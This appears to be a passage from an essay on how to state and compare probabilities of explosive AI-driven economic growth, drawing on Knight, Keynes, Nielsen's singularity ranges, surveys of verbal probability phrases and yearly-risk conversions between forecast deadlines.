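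The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The result will favor the experts by a factor of 9 if he says so, and the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1 if he does not.

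## Whether to give a single percentage, and how to state it

Nobody has a track record of forecasting breaks in economic history, so a forecaster could reasonably decline to give a percentage for a growth singularity. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes thought that some events have no calculable probability, though both conceded that people have to act anyway.

### Events without precedent

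Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker faces risk, because he cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Under uncertainty, the situation is so unusual that there is no group of similar cases to count.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. In his view, people cope by assuming that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and that the majority knows better than they do. Forecasters of explosive growth make the same assumptions when they extend the 2% trend, infer beliefs from bond yields and average surveys. Keynes expected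 judgments with such weak foundations to change suddenly and violently, much as they did in November 2026.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a modern version of the objection. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a trusted theory or a good track record, but they argue that nobody has any of these for human extinction caused by AI. A track record is especially unhelpful for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Showing that the other is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

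They object specifically to using extinction estimates in public policy, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests, because a government must justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them. They consider forecasts of AI's economic effects more achievable. A growth singularity falls between the two, since it has two rough precedents (farming and industry) and a body of theory, but the precedents are few and the theorists disagree. That seems to justify distrusting precise figures but not omitting figures altogether. The problem with rare events still applies in full, however, because no track record could show whether a skeptic who says 1% should have said 0.01%.

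### Why a decision needs odds

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a plan for workers who lose their jobs, and the plan will save $20 billion if explosive growth comes and nothing otherwise. If only the money matters, the plan is worth funding when the probability of explosive growth is above 5%. Officials who refuse to estimate that probability must still decide whether to fund the plan, so they will act as if it were above or below 5%.

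Knight accepted this point. He wrote that when a person faces a single case, it makes no difference to their conduct whether they can measure the uncertainty. In his example, a man who knows that an urn contains red and black balls, but not how many of each, must treat the colors as equally likely if he has to bet. Milton Friedman, quoted in Mises Wire, went further and rejected Knight's distinction, because economists can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

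This argument shows that a decision-maker needs a number, but not that anyone has a good one. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* replies that a probability is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much someone knows. Heads should get a 50% chance whether the coin is fair or biased in an unknown direction. Since the figure doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, a forecaster can state the evidence too, so that people don't have to ask.

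Refusing to estimate does not make someone neutral either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable.

### What people understand by "likely"

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%. *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) reports that Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

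Ten years later, US military chiefs gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* recounts that Kennedy allegedly found it more encouraging than that.

Surveys have reproduced this confusion. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people to put numbers on such phrases. Collins reports that 90% of the answers fell between 20% and 80% for "real possibility", and between 55% and 90% for "likely". Adam Kucharski's larger quiz drew 5,174 people, and Thimons (2026) calculated the results in *Tidy Tuesday*. The table's last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of answers.

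| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

The participants chose to take the quiz, and most were native English speakers from Britain or the United States, so a broader sample might disagree even more. Official definitions don't resolve the disagreement. British government documents use "realistic possibility" to mean 40–50% (Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*), while the typical participant said 60%.

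Readers understand a probability word better when the number is next to it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports. Readers' interpretations agreed with the official meaning 32% on average without numbers, and 66% with the official range in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions made little difference. The order may also matter. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely" before "20% chance" tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range. When the number came first, answers were spread evenly around the correct one.

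People can also misjudge what a number implies. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower. But because Khan gave a number, they could see how large their disagreement with her was.

### A range of reasonable probabilities

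In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed a compromise between giving a single probability and giving none. He divided Vinge's scenario into three steps and gave each a range of probabilities that a reasonable person could hold. Each probability is conditional on the previous steps having happened.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
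|---|---|---|
| People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| These computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| The result transforms the world beyond recognition | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

Nielsen justified the limits by pointing to overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He argued that anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance was claiming an insight nobody had, since even experts did not understand how the brain works, and that anyone who gave it 99% was ignoring unknown obstacles and the possible decline of civilization. He found the low end of the result most striking, because even a person who took the most skeptical reasonable view of every step would give the singularity a 1 in 500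 chance, which he thought too high to dismiss.

AI progress since 2011 has mostly raised that low end. If the first step now has a 95% chance, the widest range becomes 2–77%, so the lowest reasonable estimate has risen almost tenfold while the highest has barely changed.

The ranges are still judgments, and the result depends on the number of steps. Suppose we add a fourth step to Nielsen's list, that the transformation shows up as explosive GDP growth, and give it 10–90%. The widest range would then change to 0.02–66%. A skeptic could make the lower limit as low as they like by dividing the story into more steps.

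A range can settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the break-even point. A precaution worth buying at any probability above 0.5% is worth buying for everyone whose estimate falls in Nielsen's moderate range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which make sense across a range of estimates. But the moderate range includes probabilities above and below the 5% needed to justify the $1 billion plan, so the government can't use it to decide whether to buy the plan.

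The government then has to weigh the values within the range. If it considers every value in each of Nielsen's widest ranges equally plausible and treats the steps as independent, the average of the product is 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.55, or about 14%, and it should buy the plan. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that such averages mislead when the possible values differ by orders of magnitude. The average hides how much the values vary, but it is the right figure for a single choice. Someone who thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 1% or 39% should pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, the same as someone who is sure the chance is 20%.

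The range matters when more evidence may arrive. A study that settled the question would move the first person to 1% or 39% and leave the second at 20%. The first person therefore has more reason to pay for the study or to wait for it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts of AGI to build scenarios, as defense planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. This works for inexpensive preparations. Planners who can't afford to prepare for everything still need at least a rough idea of which scenarios are more probable.

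### A vague claim rewritten as a forecast

No outcome could refute the claim that "a singularity is quite possible". With invented figures, a full statement of the same view could read:

> My personal judgment on 5 December 2026 is that there is an 8% chance that, in at least one quarter by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will be at least 15% above its highest quarterly level as of a year earlier. The first release of the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly figures that shows such a rise settles the question. I put the chance that AI systems will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2030 at 50%. If they can, the chance of 15% growth is 15%, and if they can't, it is 1%. The estimate is as high as 8% because AI already speeds up its own development and companies can copy software workers quickly, but no higher because power plants, factories and permits take years.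 A year of 6% growth before 2030, other than in a recovery from a recession, would raise the estimate to about 25%. It would fall to about 3% if AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2028 but output per hour is still growing by less than 3% a year in 2030.

The forecaster could add a table for people who care about other thresholds and dates:

| Growth in a year | By end of 2033 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 |
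|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 15% or more | 8% | 20% | 35% |
| 30% or more | 2% | 10% | 20% |

The parts of a forecast have to agree with one another. The conditional figures give 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 1% = 8%, and the table is consistent across thresholds and dates. If a forecaster finds a contradiction before publishing, they know that at least one of their estimates is wrong.

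Alexander's list of opinions on Astral Codex Ten takes a similar approach to AI capabilities. He defines each event, gives the dates by which it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, and adds arguments for earlier and later dates. A government would also need to know whether a particular action would change the chance of an event, and Sarma and colleagues point out that officials learn little about this from being told the chance is 20%. The forecaster could give separate figures for different policies, such as 10% if the government speeds up permits for power plants and 6% if it does not.

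### Comparing different deadlines

The odds in the August 2026 bet imply a 20% chance by the end of 2033. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 19%, but by 2100. To compare such figures, one can ask what constant yearly risk would produce each. If the probability is *P* over *T* years, the yearly risk *h* is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

The period from August 2026 to the end of 2033 is about 7.4 years, so *h* is 1 − 0.8^(1/7.4), or 3.0%. Dividing 20% by 7.4 gives 2.7%, which is slightly too low because the risk in later years applies only if the event hasn't happened yet. The last column of the table shows the probability over 7.4 years for each yearly risk.

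| Estimate | Probability | Period | Yearly risk | Over 7.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moll–MacAskill odds, 15% US growth | 20% | 2026–2033 | 3.0% | 20% |
| Barnett's odds, 30% world growth | 20% | 2023–2042 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Davidson, 30% world growth | 30% | 2021–2100 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Tournament experts, 15% world growth | 19% | 2022–2100 | 0.3% | 2% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 15% world growth | 2.75% | 2022–2100 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

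The conversion removes only the difference in deadlines. The rows still describe different events, and some of the estimates are years old.

The yearly risk probably rises over time. Explosive growth in 2027 would require AI that can replace most workers, and enough chips and robots to use it, almost at once. By 2033, companies will have had time to build them. A forecaster might put the risk at 0.5% in 2027 and 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% in the following years. That also gives a total of about 20% by the end of 2033, but the chance before 2030 is only 3.5%, compared with almost 10% at a constant risk. If explosive growth hasn't started by 2030, this forecaster should give it a 17% chance of starting in the remaining four years, while someone who assumed a constant risk should give it 11%.

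Over a longer period, the yearly risk may fall again. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI cannot cause explosive growth, and that otherwise the yearly risk is 6%. The overall yearly risk starts at 3%. After twenty years without an explosion, the forecaster should think it more likely that AI can't cause one, so the overall yearly risk drops to about 1.3%. Extending a constant 3% to 2100 would give a probability of 89%, although this forecaster's probability of an explosion by then should never exceed 50%.

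Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Counting from 2026 to the end of each year, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not already, is at least 13% at first and about 6% after 2027. Converting his 50% for 2034 into a constant annual chance would hide how much of that probability he places in the early years.

### Digits and labels

Astral Codex Ten cites studies in which superforecasters' extra digits were informative, so events they gave 23% happened closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. Those forecasters could learn from many resolved questions, but no one has had such feedback on growth singularities, and wording alone can move the answers by much more than three points. Between 10% and 90%, rounding to the nearest 5 points is precise enough. Even rounding 23% to 20% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009 if 23% is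 correct.

One significant digit is enough for smaller probabilities, such as 3%, 0.3% or 1 in 1,000, because the forecaster can usually defend only the order of magnitude. When multiplying several probabilities, it is better to round only the final result.

Writers should also say where a figure came from, since a personal belief, a betting price and a model's output can all be 20%. "Clancy puts the chance at 10–20%" reports a belief, and other people can ask for his reasons. A betting price should come with the odds and the date, as in "At 4:1 in August 2026, a backer would break even in money at 20%." That break-even figure doesn't show what either bettor believes.

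Modelers should report a model's result as a share of its simulations, as in "both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations", and then state the main things that the model leaves out. If they also want to say how likely the event is, they should give a second figure, labeled as their own judgment, that allows for the chance that the model is wrong.
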